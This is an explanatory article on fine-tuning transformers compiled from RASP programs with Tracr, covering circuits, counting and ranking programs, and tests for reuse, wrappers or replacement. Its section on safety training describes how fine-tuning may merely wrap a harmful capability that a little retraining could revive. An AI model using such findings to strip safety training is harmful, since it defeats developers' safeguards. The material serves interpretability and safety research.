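# Fine-tuning transformers compiled from known programs

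## What a compiled transformer is and why researchers fine-tune one

A transformer is the kind of neural network that today's language models use. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by, which are normally learned from data. To make a compiled transformer, someone instead writes a short program, and a compiler (software that translates a program into a lower-level form) turns it into weights that carry it out. The program describes how the model does its job, so nobody has to work that out afterwards.

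Researchers fine-tune compiled transformers, which means training them further on a new task, to see what the extra training does to a mechanism they already know. The models are tiny and the tasks are simple, such as counting the letter "a" in a string. Researchers use them to study whether fine-tuning changes what a model can do or mostly how it uses the abilities it already had, which is also an open question for large models.

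### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, and from then on every position in the sequence has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its own result to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write one layer as two additions:

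x_mid = x + Attention(X)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Here x is the stream at one position, and X stands for the streams at that position and all earlier ones. Because layers only add to the stream, a late layer can use what a much earlier one added.

The attention part has several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at each position up to it. It compares the query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negatives to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the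 two matrices are its neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible output.

Training sets all these matrices by gradient descent. The loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones. The gradient gives how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. A weight whose gradient is close to zero hardly changes, even when the output is very wrong.

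Fine-tuning is training that starts from a base model that already does something. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses the term only for further training on a smaller dataset, often at a learning rate ten to a thousand times lower than in the original training. A compiled model had no original training, so the experimenter decides what counts as a low rate.

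### Circuits and superposition

A circuit is the set of model parts and connections that carries out a given computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced a small circuit in a model trained on Python code. It closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so the final position attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

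Gao and colleagues got such a clean circuit because they had forced almost all of the model's weights to be zero. In ordinary models with the same overall loss, the smallest circuits they could find were about 16 times larger.

One suspected reason for the mess is superposition, which means storing more features (properties of the input that the model represents) than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap. For example, a model could store three features in a two-dimensional residual stream by giving them directions 120 degrees apart. Reading off the first feature then gives 1 when only that feature is present and −1/2 when only the second is, and a neuron that sets negatives to zero removes this error. When both are present, the reading is 1/2 instead of 1, so the scheme relies on the features rarely occurring together.

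In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) compressed a compiled model into fewer dimensions than its compiler had given it. The variables needed for the calculation mostly kept their own directions, while the codes for position in the sequence, which never occur together, overlapped.

### Reuse, wrapper or replacement

Fine-tuning a model that counts the letter "a" to count "b" could change it in three ways. The model might reuse the old circuit, with the same attention head and neurons doing the counting but now matched to "b". Training might instead replace that circuit with a different one. Or the model might keep counting "a" and learn a small step near the output that converts the old count into the new answer. Jain and colleagues call this step a wrapper and write the result as g∘f, where f is the original ability and g is the learned transformation. A wrapper can work only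 if the two counts are related, for example if every training string has exactly one more "b" than "a". On such strings all three models give the right answers, so it's impossible to tell from their outputs which change took place.

Published findings on ordinary language models disagree. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) describes a circuit in Llama-7B that keeps track of which object belongs with which label. It reports that the same circuit, without adjustment, stayed highly accurate in three fine-tuned versions of the model, which suggests that fine-tuning reused it. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose mathematical tasks on which the base models did badly, and found that the connections in the circuit changed two to three times as much as the parts did. They argue that earlier studies chose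 tasks the base model could already do, which left fine-tuning little to build.

They may well be right, but the conclusion can also depend on the choice of measure. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuned models whose raw internal activity looks largely unchanged, but looks substantially altered when translated into a long list of mostly inactive features.

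A deeper difficulty is that the "original circuit" in an ordinary model is itself a guess produced by a search procedure. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched the small language model GPT-2 for circuits that pick the right name to complete a sentence. They found two that each scored 100% with the rest of the model switched off, yet the two shared only 96 of their 2,351 connections. A researcher who found one before fine-tuning and the other after it would report near-total replacement even if the model had not changed. Chen and colleagues had to steer their search away from the first circuit to find the second, so ordinary searches might return circuits that differ less.

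The search method alone can change which circuit is found, though. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran two standard methods on the same tasks and measured overlap as the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while a single method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. High overlap between the circuits found before and after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of reuse, since the shared parts may just be ones that every task needs.

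The problem also occurs in small networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested every possible sub-network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied pretrained language models. He took groups of 12 neurons that could change the answer to a two-step question and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each shift the model's preference on their own.

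Researchers already know the starting circuit of a compiled model, so they don't have to search for it. They know which dimensions of the residual stream hold each variable, which head moves it, and which layers do nothing. Lindner and colleagues compare interpretability research without such models to inventing a microscope lens with no familiar object to point it at.

Researchers know the model's mechanism for certain only before fine-tuning. Once fine-tuning changes the weights, the model is partly learned, and there may again be several good accounts of how it works. Researchers who know where to look can still test directly whether the original mechanism is running and whether the new answer depends on it. These experiments are less realistic, though, because Tracr's weights look little like the weights that training produces, and Lindner and colleagues themselves advise interpreting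 experiments on compiled models with care.

### From RASP to the first fine-tuning study

This line of work began with RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) proposed in *Thinking Like Transformers*. They noted that recurrent networks, an older design, have a natural abstract counterpart in finite-state machines, while transformers had none. RASP's few operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations change each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Select and aggregate together pick out positions and average over them, as an attention head does. RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer cannot repeat its layers as many times as an input might require.

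Weiss and colleagues could work out from a RASP program how many layers and heads a transformer would need, but they still used training to get the weights. For a program that counts how many distinct tokens share the same frequency, they trained a two-layer transformer on both the correct outputs and the program's attention patterns, and it reached 99.9% accuracy.

Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind built Tracr, which writes a transformer's weights directly instead of training them. They suggested using compiled models, among other uses, as a testbed for studying how learning affects circuits. Jain and colleagues took up this suggestion in a 2023 preprint, published at ICLR in 2024, which seems to be the first study to fine-tune compiled models. They studied both compiled models and small transformers that had learned to count from artificially generated strings. They concluded that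 fine-tuning mostly adds wrappers and rarely alters the underlying ability.

Researchers have since used compiled programs in other ways. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) describes a way to train a pretrained language model to adopt the internal representations of a compiled one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions one collection of 121 RASP programs and another of 86 with compiled models. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (January 2026) still listed program size and the variety of operations as serious limits. By November, in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) had written exact arithmetic circuits directly into two pretrained models of three and four billion parameters, without any training. The models answered 99.17% and 100% of six-digit problems correctly. Sah wanted reliable arithmetic and did not study what fine-tuning does to a known circuit.

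### Why the answer matters for safety training

Developers rely on fine-tuning to stop language models from doing harmful things. If the training deletes a harmful ability, anyone who wants it back has to teach it from scratch, but if the training only wraps the ability, the circuit is still in the weights and a little more training may bring it out again. Jain and colleagues warn that a developer could remove a safety wrapper by accident while fine-tuning the model for a task that seems unrelated to safety.

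Researchers also found some evidence outside the counting tasks. They trained small story-writing models to stop producing plot twists, then trained them to produce twists again. These models learned to produce twists faster than models that had never seen them in their original training.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) gives a related reason for concern in a larger model. It examines attention heads that lead a model to drop a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. These heads exist before any assistant training. Fine-tuning the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing such a hint, was enough to bring out the behaviour in chat. So a short fine-tuning run can activate an existing mechanism that its data never target.

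Compiled models can show whether ordinary fine-tuning can leave an old circuit active beneath correct new behaviour, and whether the usual tests would detect it. But a model that counts letters is very different from one that refuses dangerous requests, so experiments on compiled models alone cannot establish what fine-tuning does in the second kind of model.

To run such a study, researchers write a program, compile it into a base model, and choose a new task, controlling how it relates to the original. They fine-tune the model on the new task and then test, part by part, whether the new answers still depend on the old circuit. They often also retrain the model on its original task to see how quickly the ability returns.

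## Write the program and compile it into weights

The researcher first writes a RASP program that specifies how the base model should do its original task, then chooses an alphabet and a maximum string length and runs Tracr to get the weights. Jain and colleagues wrote two five-line programs. One counts how often "a" occurs in a string, and the other finds which of the string's letters comes fifth in alphabetical order.

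Several programs can solve the same task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first, and the other two check for duplicates by counting. So whoever writes the program chooses both the task and the mechanism that fine-tuning will start from.

### The operations of RASP

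A RASP program is built from sequence operations, which are functions that take the input string and return one value for each position. RASP has two built-in sequence operations. `tokens` returns the letters, and `indices` returns their positions, which for "hello" are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. A transformer holds these values in its residual stream.

An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there. On "hello", `3 * indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, and `tokens == "l"` is true at the two l's and false elsewhere. In a transformer, the MLP layers compute these operations. RASP allows any elementwise function because a large enough MLP can approximate practically any function.

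Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, move information between positions, and together they correspond to an attention head. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a test, such as "equal" or "less than". It returns a grid with one row for each query position and one column for each key position, and puts a 1 wherever the key passes the test against the query. This grid corresponds to the head's attention pattern. `aggregate` takes the grid and a third sequence, the values, and for each row averages the values at the positions marked 1.

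It's easy to get the order of the arguments wrong, and the counting program depends on it. Weiss and colleagues put the keys first and the queries second. An example in the Tracr paper by Lindner and colleagues agrees. They apply `select(indices, [1, 0, 2], <)` to "abc" and get this grid:

```
1 0 0
0 0 0
1 1 0
```

The first row belongs to the query 1, and only index 0 is less than 1. The second row is empty because no index is less than 0, and the third contains indices 0 and 1 because both are less than 2. If the queries came first, the top row would be 1 0 1. One appendix of the same paper writes `select` with the query first, but only as general notation. The Python code in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) also has the keys first.

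With this grid and the values 10, 20, 30, `aggregate` returns 10, 0, 15. The 0 is a default for the empty row, and 15 is the average of 10 and 20.

The last operation, `selector_width`, counts the 1s in each row, which gives 1, 0, 2 for the same grid. Weiss and colleagues built it from `select` and `aggregate`. Tracr treats it as a separate operation and compiles it into one attention head followed by an MLP.

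Weiss and colleagues tested how well RASP matches real transformers by training models of the size each program requires, and then smaller ones. The program for reversing a string needs two layers. Trained models averaged 99.9% accuracy with two layers and 23.1% with one. Sorting was the main exception, since removing a layer lowered accuracy only from 99.8% to 99.0%. The smaller sorting models seem to have counted how often each letter occurred and built the sorted string from the counts, which is possible when the alphabet is small. So RASP is a fairly good guide to what a transformer of a given size can do, but a trained model may still use a different method from the one a person would write.

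### The counting program

With clearer names for the variables, the counting program of Jain and colleagues is:

```
flag   = (tokens == "a")
chosen = select(flag, indices, ==)
count  = selector_width(chosen)
itself = select(indices, indices, ==)
output = aggregate(itself, count)
```

The first line marks every "a" with 1 and every other letter with 0. (The values are actually true and false, but Tracr's version of RASP runs in Python, which treats them as equal to 1 and 0.) The second line uses these flags as keys and the position numbers as queries, so each position selects the letters whose flag equals its own index. Position 0 selects every letter that isn't an "a", position 1 selects every "a", and later positions select nothing because no flag is greater than 1.

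On the string "c a b a a" this gives:

| Index | Letter | Flag | Letters it selects | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c | 0 | c, b | 2 |
| 1 | a | 1 | a, a, a | 3 |
| 2 | b | 0 | none | 0 |
| 3 | a | 1 | none | 0 |
| 4 | a | 1 | none | 0 |

The number of a's therefore appears only at index 1, and anyone who measures the model has to read the answer there. Index 0 holds the number of other letters. If the arguments of `select` were swapped, each position would select only the index that equals its own flag, so the program would output 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 instead of counting letters.

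A simpler design would compare the flags with the constant 1, and then every position would hold the count. Jain and colleagues used a more complex mechanism in their base model, though the task doesn't require it.

The program also needs attention that includes later positions. Language models normally use causal attention, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. At index 1 of "c a b a a", a causal head would attend only to "c a" and count one "a". RASP lets every position attend to the whole string by default, and so does Tracr unless the user asks for causal attention.

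In the last two lines, each position selects itself and copies its own count into the output. This doesn't change the answer, but it adds an attention head to the compiled model, and with it a third block (a block is one attention layer followed by one MLP).

### From the program to a list of parts

Tracr compiles a program into weights in six steps. First, it traces the program and builds a graph of its dependencies. In the counting program, `flag` depends on `tokens`, `count` depends on `flag` and `indices`, and `output` depends on `count` and `indices`.

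In the second step, Tracr works out which values each sequence operation can take. The user has to fix the alphabet and the maximum length so that every variable has a finite list of possible values. The flag can be true or false, and if strings have at most five letters, the count can be any whole number from 0 to 5. Tracr uses simple rules to build these lists, so they may include values that never occur.

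The lists matter because they determine how much room a variable takes up in the residual stream. Tracr has two ways to encode a variable:

- A categorical variable gets one dimension for each possible value. The dimension for the current value holds a 1 and the others hold 0, which is called a one-hot encoding. The count of 3 is then 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.
- A numerical variable gets a single dimension, and the number stored there is the value itself.

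Variables are categorical unless the programmer marks them as numerical. The choice often depends on what the program does with the variable later. A head that averages needs a numerical variable, since the average of the one-hot vectors for "a" and "b" doesn't stand for any letter. A head that compares keys with queries needs categorical variables for both.

Lindner and colleagues use both encodings in a program that computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". On "x a c x" it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled model has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the inputs: one-hot codes for the letter and position, plus a constant 1. The other two hold numbers, one for whether the current letter is "x" and one for the fraction.

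### How the parts become weights

In the third step Tracr translates each operation into weights, separately from the others. It fills in matrices from a library of hand-designed parts.

An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, which is a lookup table if the operation's input and output are both categorical. In the counting program, the table for the flag maps the dimension for "a" to the dimension for "true", and the dimension for every other letter to the dimension for "false". Changing the program to count "b" instead would change only this table.

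An operation on two categorical variables needs a neuron for each pair of values. If x and y are the dimensions for one pair, the neuron computes max(0, x + y − 1), which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The second matrix of the MLP looks up the answer for that pair. For numerical inputs, Tracr builds a step function. The first matrix finds which step the input falls on, and the second gives the output for that step.

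An attention head takes more work. The score that position i gives to position j is

score(i, j) = x_i · W_QK · x_jᵀ

where x_i and x_j are the residual streams at the two positions. Each entry of the matrix W_QK links one dimension of the query position to one dimension of the key position. For the selector in the counting program, Tracr needs just two entries equal to 1. One links "index is 0" to "flag is false", and the other links "index is 1" to "flag is true". All the other entries for this selector are 0, so a selected position scores 1 and any other position scores 0.

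These scores alone can't handle empty rows, which RASP allows and the counting program produces at every index from 2 upwards. A head turns scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The weights always add up to one, so the head must attend to something even when the row is empty.

Tracr gets around this with a beginning-of-sequence token, a special token that it requires at the start of every input. This start token has no index of its own in RASP, so the first letter still has index 0. Tracr gives it a fixed score and then multiplies all the scores by 100:

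W_QK = 100 × (W_select + β · W_start)

Here W_select holds the entries for the selector, and W_start gives the start token a score of 1 from every position. The number β is 1/2 or 1, depending on what the head is for.

For an ordinary `aggregate`, β is 1/2. Selected positions then score 100, the start token 50 and all other positions 0. If the head selects anything, the start token's weight is about e⁻⁵⁰ (2 × 10⁻²²) times that of a selected position. If it selects nothing, the start token has the highest score and gets almost all of the attention. The token adds nothing to the output, so the result is the default.

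The factor of 100 makes the attention weights almost exactly match what RASP requires, which is equal weight on the selected positions and zero on the rest. It also leaves very little gradient for later training.

A second matrix, W_OV, reads the dimensions of the value variable at the positions the head attends to and writes the result into the dimensions of the output variable.

In the fourth step, Tracr assigns the parts to layers. A part has to come after everything it depends on, and attention layers and MLPs have to alternate. Tracr chooses each part's layer based on the length of the longest chain of operations leading to that part. A layer with no parts assigned to it stays in the model and leaves the residual stream unchanged. Lindner and colleagues say this method always gives a correct model but sometimes a larger one than necessary.

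The fifth step assembles the residual stream. Every variable gets its own set of dimensions, at right angles to all the others, and keeps it through the whole network even if only one layer uses it. In the counting model for five-letter strings, the flag takes two dimensions, the count six, and the copy of the count in the output another six. Reserving dimensions this way, which learned models don't do, wastes space but makes a compiled model easy to read, because every dimension has one known meaning. A compressed model uses space more naturally but is somewhat harder to read.

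Until the last step, Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every dimension has a label, such as "index is 1". It then turns the Craft model into plain arrays of numbers. It merges parts that run side by side in the same layer, and splits W_QK and W_OV into the separate query, key, value and output matrices of a standard transformer. The result has no layer normalisation, which most transformers use to rescale the residual stream before a layer uses it.

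### The count inside the network

The counting program compiles to three blocks with one attention head each. On "c a b a a", the first attention layer does nothing, the first MLP writes the flags, and the second block does the counting.

The head in that block implements `selector_width`, for which β is 1, so the start token scores 100 like any selected letter. At index 1 the head selects the three a's and the start token, and each gets a quarter of the attention. The value that the head reads is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else. Its output is therefore

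1/(1 + 3) = 0.25

A head that selects w letters outputs 1/(1 + w). At index 0, where w is 2, it outputs 1/3. From index 2 onwards, the head attends only to the start token and outputs 1.

The MLP in the same block turns this back into a count:

1/0.25 − 1 = 3

With at most five letters, the head can output only 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 or 1/6, so Tracr builds the MLP as a step function, with one step for each value, instead of making it divide. An input of 0.25 falls on the step for a count of 3, and because the count is categorical, the MLP writes a 1 into the dimension for 3. The MLP also clears what the head wrote at the start token's position.

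The values get closer together as the counts get higher. Counts of 3 and 4 reach the MLP as 0.25 and 0.2, but counts of 10 and 11 reach it as about 0.091 and 0.083. Jain and colleagues print an example string with ten b's, so counts that high do occur.

In the third block, the head copies the count at each position into that position's output dimensions, and the MLP does nothing.

Trained models can also learn to count by diluting the attention on a start token. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head to report how often each letter occurs in a string that begins with a start token. They trained it only on the correct answers, not on the program's attention pattern, but it learned a pattern very similar to the compiled one, which focuses on the start token and all copies of the current letter. Without a start token, their program for the same task needs a second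 head. This counting method is therefore probably more natural for a trained model than the exact weights that implement it.

### The ranking program

The second program of Jain and colleagues finds the letter with a given rank. Again with new names for the variables, it is:

```
below  = select(tokens, tokens, <)
rank   = selector_width(below)
target = (rank == 4)
pick   = select(target, indices, ==)
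output = aggregate(pick, tokens)
```

For each letter, the first two lines count how many letters in the string come before it in the alphabet. The third line flags the letter that has exactly four before it. The last two lines use the same technique as the counting program. Index 1 selects the letter whose flag is 1 and copies it to the output.

Jain and colleagues call this the fifth largest element, but the code finds the fifth smallest. For their example string, "b d a f h m x p q n", they give the answer "h", which is fifth in alphabetical order. The fifth largest would be "m". The wording doesn't affect the experiment as long as the training data follow the same rule as the code.

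The program assumes that no letter in the string repeats. In "a b c d d e", each "d" has three letters that come before it alphabetically and "e" has five, so the program, which looks for a letter with exactly four, finds none. Jain and colleagues avoided this by drawing the letters for this task without replacement.

The answer again appears only at index 1. At index 0 the head selects all nine unflagged letters and averages their one-hot codes. The result is 1/9 in each of nine dimensions, which doesn't identify any one letter. This breaks Tracr's rule that a head may read categorical values only if it never attends to more than one token. Tracr compiles the program anyway, because the compiler can't check in advance whether a head will select several different letters, which depends on the input. *TracrBench* (2024) has language models write programs for Tracr, and its prompt similarly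 allows them to use `aggregate` to shift elements but warns against some other uses.

This program also compiles to three blocks with one head each, but the work falls in different places:

| Layer | Counting program | Ranking program |
|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | does nothing | outputs 1/(1 + number of letters before this one in the alphabet) |
| MLP 1 | flags each "a" | turns that into the number itself |
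| Attention 2 | outputs 1/(1 + number of selected letters) | does nothing |
| MLP 2 | turns that into the count | flags the letter with exactly four before it |
| Attention 3 | copies the count to the output | copies the flagged letter to index 1 |
| MLP 3 | does nothing | does nothing |

Compiling the program for a different rank, such as the third letter instead of the fifth, would change only the table in the second MLP. The letter that the counting program looks for is set in the first MLP, before any attention. The part that defines the task therefore comes earlier in the counting model than in the other base model.

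### What cannot be compiled

A RASP program gives one definite output at each position, while a language model gives a probability for every possible next token. The language model's circuits often consist of parts that make some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less. RASP can't express such a step, so Tracr can't compile one, although Lindner and colleagues think someone could extend the language to allow it.

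Attention in RASP also either selects a position or doesn't, and it gives all selected positions equal weight, while a learned head can give one position 70% of its attention and another 30%. Weiss and colleagues ran into this limit on a task about matching two kinds of brackets. To express the best solution, they had to add an operation to RASP that selects the best match.

Tracr restricts how selectors can be combined more than RASP does. In RASP, a programmer can join two selectors with "and" or "or", for example to select positions that hold the same letter as this one and come before it. A single attention head can implement some of these combinations. For "and", it can add the two score matrices, so that after scaling, positions that pass both tests score 200 and positions that pass only one score 100. If the start token scores 150, it draws attention away from positions that pass only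 one test.

The same sum doesn't work for "or", which should select all positions that pass at least one test equally. Positions that pass both tests score 200 and those that pass only one score 100, so the head ignores the second group. Lindner and colleagues proved that no other choice of scores solves the problem in general if the two tests, A and B, read separate variables. All positions that pass B must get the same score, whether or not they pass A. Because the score is a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a query variable with a key variable, this is possible only if A's query doesn't affect which of A's keys score higher. But among the positions that fail B, A's query must determine which keys score higher. The only exceptions are tests that don't really compare a query with a key, such as a test that always gives the same answer.

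The programmer can get around this by first combining two variables into one whose values are pairs, and then writing a single test on the pairs. This takes more dimensions, because the numbers of possible values multiply. Nine letters and 50 positions take 59 dimensions as separate variables and 450 as pairs. Tracr therefore leaves the combining to the programmer, except in simple cases where both selectors use the same keys and queries.

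A programmer can often avoid the combination. The sorting program of Weiss and colleagues uses such a combination to break ties between equal items. Lindner and colleagues got the same result by adding a small multiple of the position to each item before sorting, so that no two are equal. Changes like this let them compile programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper.

No one can compile a full language model, for the more basic reason that writing a RASP program requires knowing every step of the method. Weiss and colleagues point out that no one could write a strong language model in any programming language, and Lindner and colleagues don't expect anyone ever to compile one.

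## Choose the new task and decide what would count as reuse

Jain and colleagues chose new tasks close to the original ones. They trained the model that counts "a" to count "b", and the model that finds the fifth letter in alphabetical order to find the letter at another rank. With tasks this similar, a fine-tuned model could reach the right answer in several ways, only some of which use the old circuit. It's best to work out before training what measurements each would produce, because afterwards almost any result can look like reuse.

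### Capabilities

Jain and colleagues start by defining what it means for a model to have an ability, which they call a capability. They split each input into a part that says which task to do and a part that holds the data. (A compiled model has only one task, so its input is just the data.) A capability is a function f from the data to the right answer, such as the number of a's in a string. A model M possesses the capability if, for every input x that calls for this task, there is a layer l where

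Read_l(M(x)) = f(x_data)

Read_l is a linear readout: a single matrix that turns the activity at layer l into a score for each possible answer.

The right value therefore only has to be present somewhere inside the model, and the output can be something else. The definition also applies only to a stated range of inputs. Jain and colleagues compare this to an 8-bit adder, which can add, but only numbers that fit in 8 bits. Similarly, a counter compiled for strings of up to five letters cannot count in longer ones.

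This definition is generous. In the compiled counter, an attention head first produces 1/(1 + number of a's), and the next MLP turns that into the count. A linear readout can already recover the count from the head's output, because that output falls steadily as the count rises and the readout can divide it into one interval per count. So the model possesses the capability by this definition before the MLP has computed the count. More importantly, a fine-tuned model that still computes the number of a's but doesn't use it also possesses the capability.

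### Relevance and wrappers

Jain and colleagues classify an old capability f by how useful it is for a new task. Suppose fine-tuning could turn f into g∘f, which computes f and then applies a second function g to the result, and suppose g∘f gives the right answer on every training example. They call f strongly relevant if g∘f is also right on every other input of the new task, and weakly relevant if it fails on some of them.

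Their example is a model that has to continue a passage in keeping with its tone. The ability to recognise sentiment is strongly relevant to this task. Spotting negative words is only weakly relevant, since a model that relies on it might continue "The movie was definitely not bad" with a complaint. For the compiled counter, the ability to count a's would be strongly relevant to a new task of reporting twice their number, since g would only have to double the count.

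Jain and colleagues call g a "wrapper" when the capability is weakly relevant and they can locate the parts of the model that carry out g, which they often found in its later half. They say they have revived the capability if the model does the original task well again after they remove those parts or train it to forget them.

A wrapper around the old count can't solve the new counting task in general, because "a b" and "a b b" both contain one a but different numbers of b's. It can work only if the two counts are linked in the training data.

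### Correlated data

Jain and colleagues build this link by choosing training strings in which the two counts always differ by a fixed number q:

number of b's − number of a's = q

With q = 1, the rule "count the a's and add one" is right on every training string. In this table, the first three strings have the correlation and the last one doesn't:

| String | a's | b's (correct answer) | a's plus one |
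|---|---|---|---|
| c b d e | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a b c b | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| b a b a b | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| a c a a b | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The difference q must not be zero. If every string had as many b's as a's, the base model would already get every answer right and there would be almost nothing to learn.

The researcher can also mix correlated and uncorrelated strings. Jain and colleagues write C_Tr for the probability that a training example has the correlation and C_Te for the same probability in the test set. For compiled models they used seven values of C_Tr, from 0 to 1, and tested each fine-tuned model on a fully correlated set (C_Te = 1) and an uncorrelated one (C_Te = 0). If C_Tr is 0.8, a wrapper is wrong on one fifth of the training strings, and those errors still produce a gradient. A wrapper makes no errors when C_Tr is 1, so further training on the same data will not push the model towards counting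 b's.

In an uncorrelated test set of random 45-letter strings drawn from a nine-letter alphabet, the b's outnumber the a's by exactly one about 12% of the time. A pure wrapper would get these strings right by luck, so it's better to leave them out.

Accuracy on the original task can also be misleading. A model with a wrapper outputs the number of a's plus one, so it scores zero on the original task even though the old circuit is intact. Jain and colleagues score outputs against the number of a's and against the number of b's. Also scoring them against the number of a's plus one would identify a wrapper directly on uncorrelated strings.

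For the ranking task, the correlation is a fixed distance in the alphabet. In one version, the seventh-ranked letter is always three places after the fifth-ranked letter, so if the fifth is "f", the seventh is "i". A model could then find the fifth-ranked letter as before and move three places along, without looking for the seventh.

### Forecasts from the source code

Because the original mechanism is a program, the researcher can write the program for the new task and see which lines differ. For the two tasks of Jain and colleagues, it's one line each:

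```
flag = (tokens == "a")    becomes    flag = (tokens == "b")
target = (rank == 4)      becomes    target = (rank == 6)
```

The second change makes the ranking program look for the seventh letter instead of the fifth. The researcher can also compile the new program with the same alphabet and maximum length, then subtract one set of weights from the other. The weights that differ are the ones fine-tuning would have to change to make the same edit as the programmer.

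In the counting model, these weights are all in the first MLP's table of flags. We therefore predict that the head in the second block will attend to b's instead of a's, and that the step that converts its output to a count will not change.

In the ranking model, they are in the second MLP, after the sorting. Every rank depends on the sorting, so the attention pattern in the first block should stay the same. The head in the third block should attend to a different letter. If training disrupts the first block's pattern, the forecast is wrong, even if the model gives the right answers.

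These forecasts show which change is shortest for a programmer, but gradient descent may well find a different one first. A wrapper on the counting model has to change the answer for every possible count, so that 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2, and so on. This takes more changes than editing the flags, but they can all be made in the last MLP, which does nothing in the base model. The gradient has to pass back through more of the model to reach the flags, including the MLP that converts the head's output and an attention head whose attention weights are almost exactly zero or equal shares. A wrapper may therefore be easier to learn, even on data where the edit would be the better solution.

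### Four possible outcomes

Jain and colleagues consider three things that fine-tuning might do to an unwanted capability: transform it slightly, delete it, or make more use of another capability that the model already has. A compiled model has a single known circuit, so it allows a different division. The four outcomes below, and the predictions for them, are inferences from the layout of the compiled counter and do not come from Jain and colleagues:

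- Wrapper: the model still counts a's, and a late step adds one.
- Edit in place: the first MLP now flags b's, and the old head and MLP count them. This is g∘f turned around. The model computes f(h(x)), where h swaps the letters "a" and "b" before the old circuit does its work. It's the clearest case of reuse.
- Second circuit beside the first: the model counts b's somewhere else and uses that count, while the old circuit goes on counting a's for nothing. There is room for this, because the original program selects no letters at index 2 and beyond. Index 2 could count b's, and the last head could fetch the result from there.
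- Replacement: training overwrites the old circuit, and a different one counts b's.

Researchers have several tests for telling these apart. They can look at what a head attends to, train a probe (a linear readout) to find the old count, delete a few weights, retrain the model on its original task, or swap in an internal value from another string. On uncorrelated strings, the predictions are:

| Test | Wrapper | Edit in place | Second circuit | Replacement |
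|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | a's plus one | b's | b's | b's |
| Attention from index 1 in the second block | to a's | to b's | to a's | no forecast |
| Probe for the number of a's | succeeds | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Deleting a few weights | restores the count of a's | doesn't | might | doesn't |
| Retraining on a's, compared with a model that learned to count b's from scratch | faster | faster | faster | about as fast |
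| Swapping in the old circuit's count from another string | output follows that string's a's | output follows that string's b's | no effect | no consistent effect |

Fast retraining fits three of the four outcomes, so it does little to identify which one happened. The probe and the swap together distinguish all four. These predictions assume clean cases, but a real model could end up with a mixture, such as a weak wrapper plus a partial count of b's.

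### Attention maps and probes

An attention map is a grid that shows how much each position attends to every other. In a compiled counter it's easy to read, because index 1 attends only to the a's and the start token. Jain and colleagues compare the maps before and after fine-tuning, but they treat attention to a letter as only a crude sign that the letter affects the model's answer.

An attention map can mislead because it leaves out the values the head reads at the positions it attends to. Suppose that after fine-tuning, index 1 attends equally to the a's, the b's and the start token. If the values haven't changed, the head outputs 1/(1 + a's + b's). This is 1/4 both for two a's and one b and for one a and two b's, so the model can't recover either count from it. But the map would look as if the model had learned to count b's while keeping its count of a's. If training has also changed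 the values, the head might tell the letters apart, but the map would look the same.

Jain and colleagues used probes to look for information directly in the small transformers that had learned to count from examples. They trained a separate linear probe for 4,000 steps on the output of each of the model's six blocks, at the position where the model gives its answer. If a probe can recover the number of a's from a model that now counts b's, some of the old computation still seems to be running.

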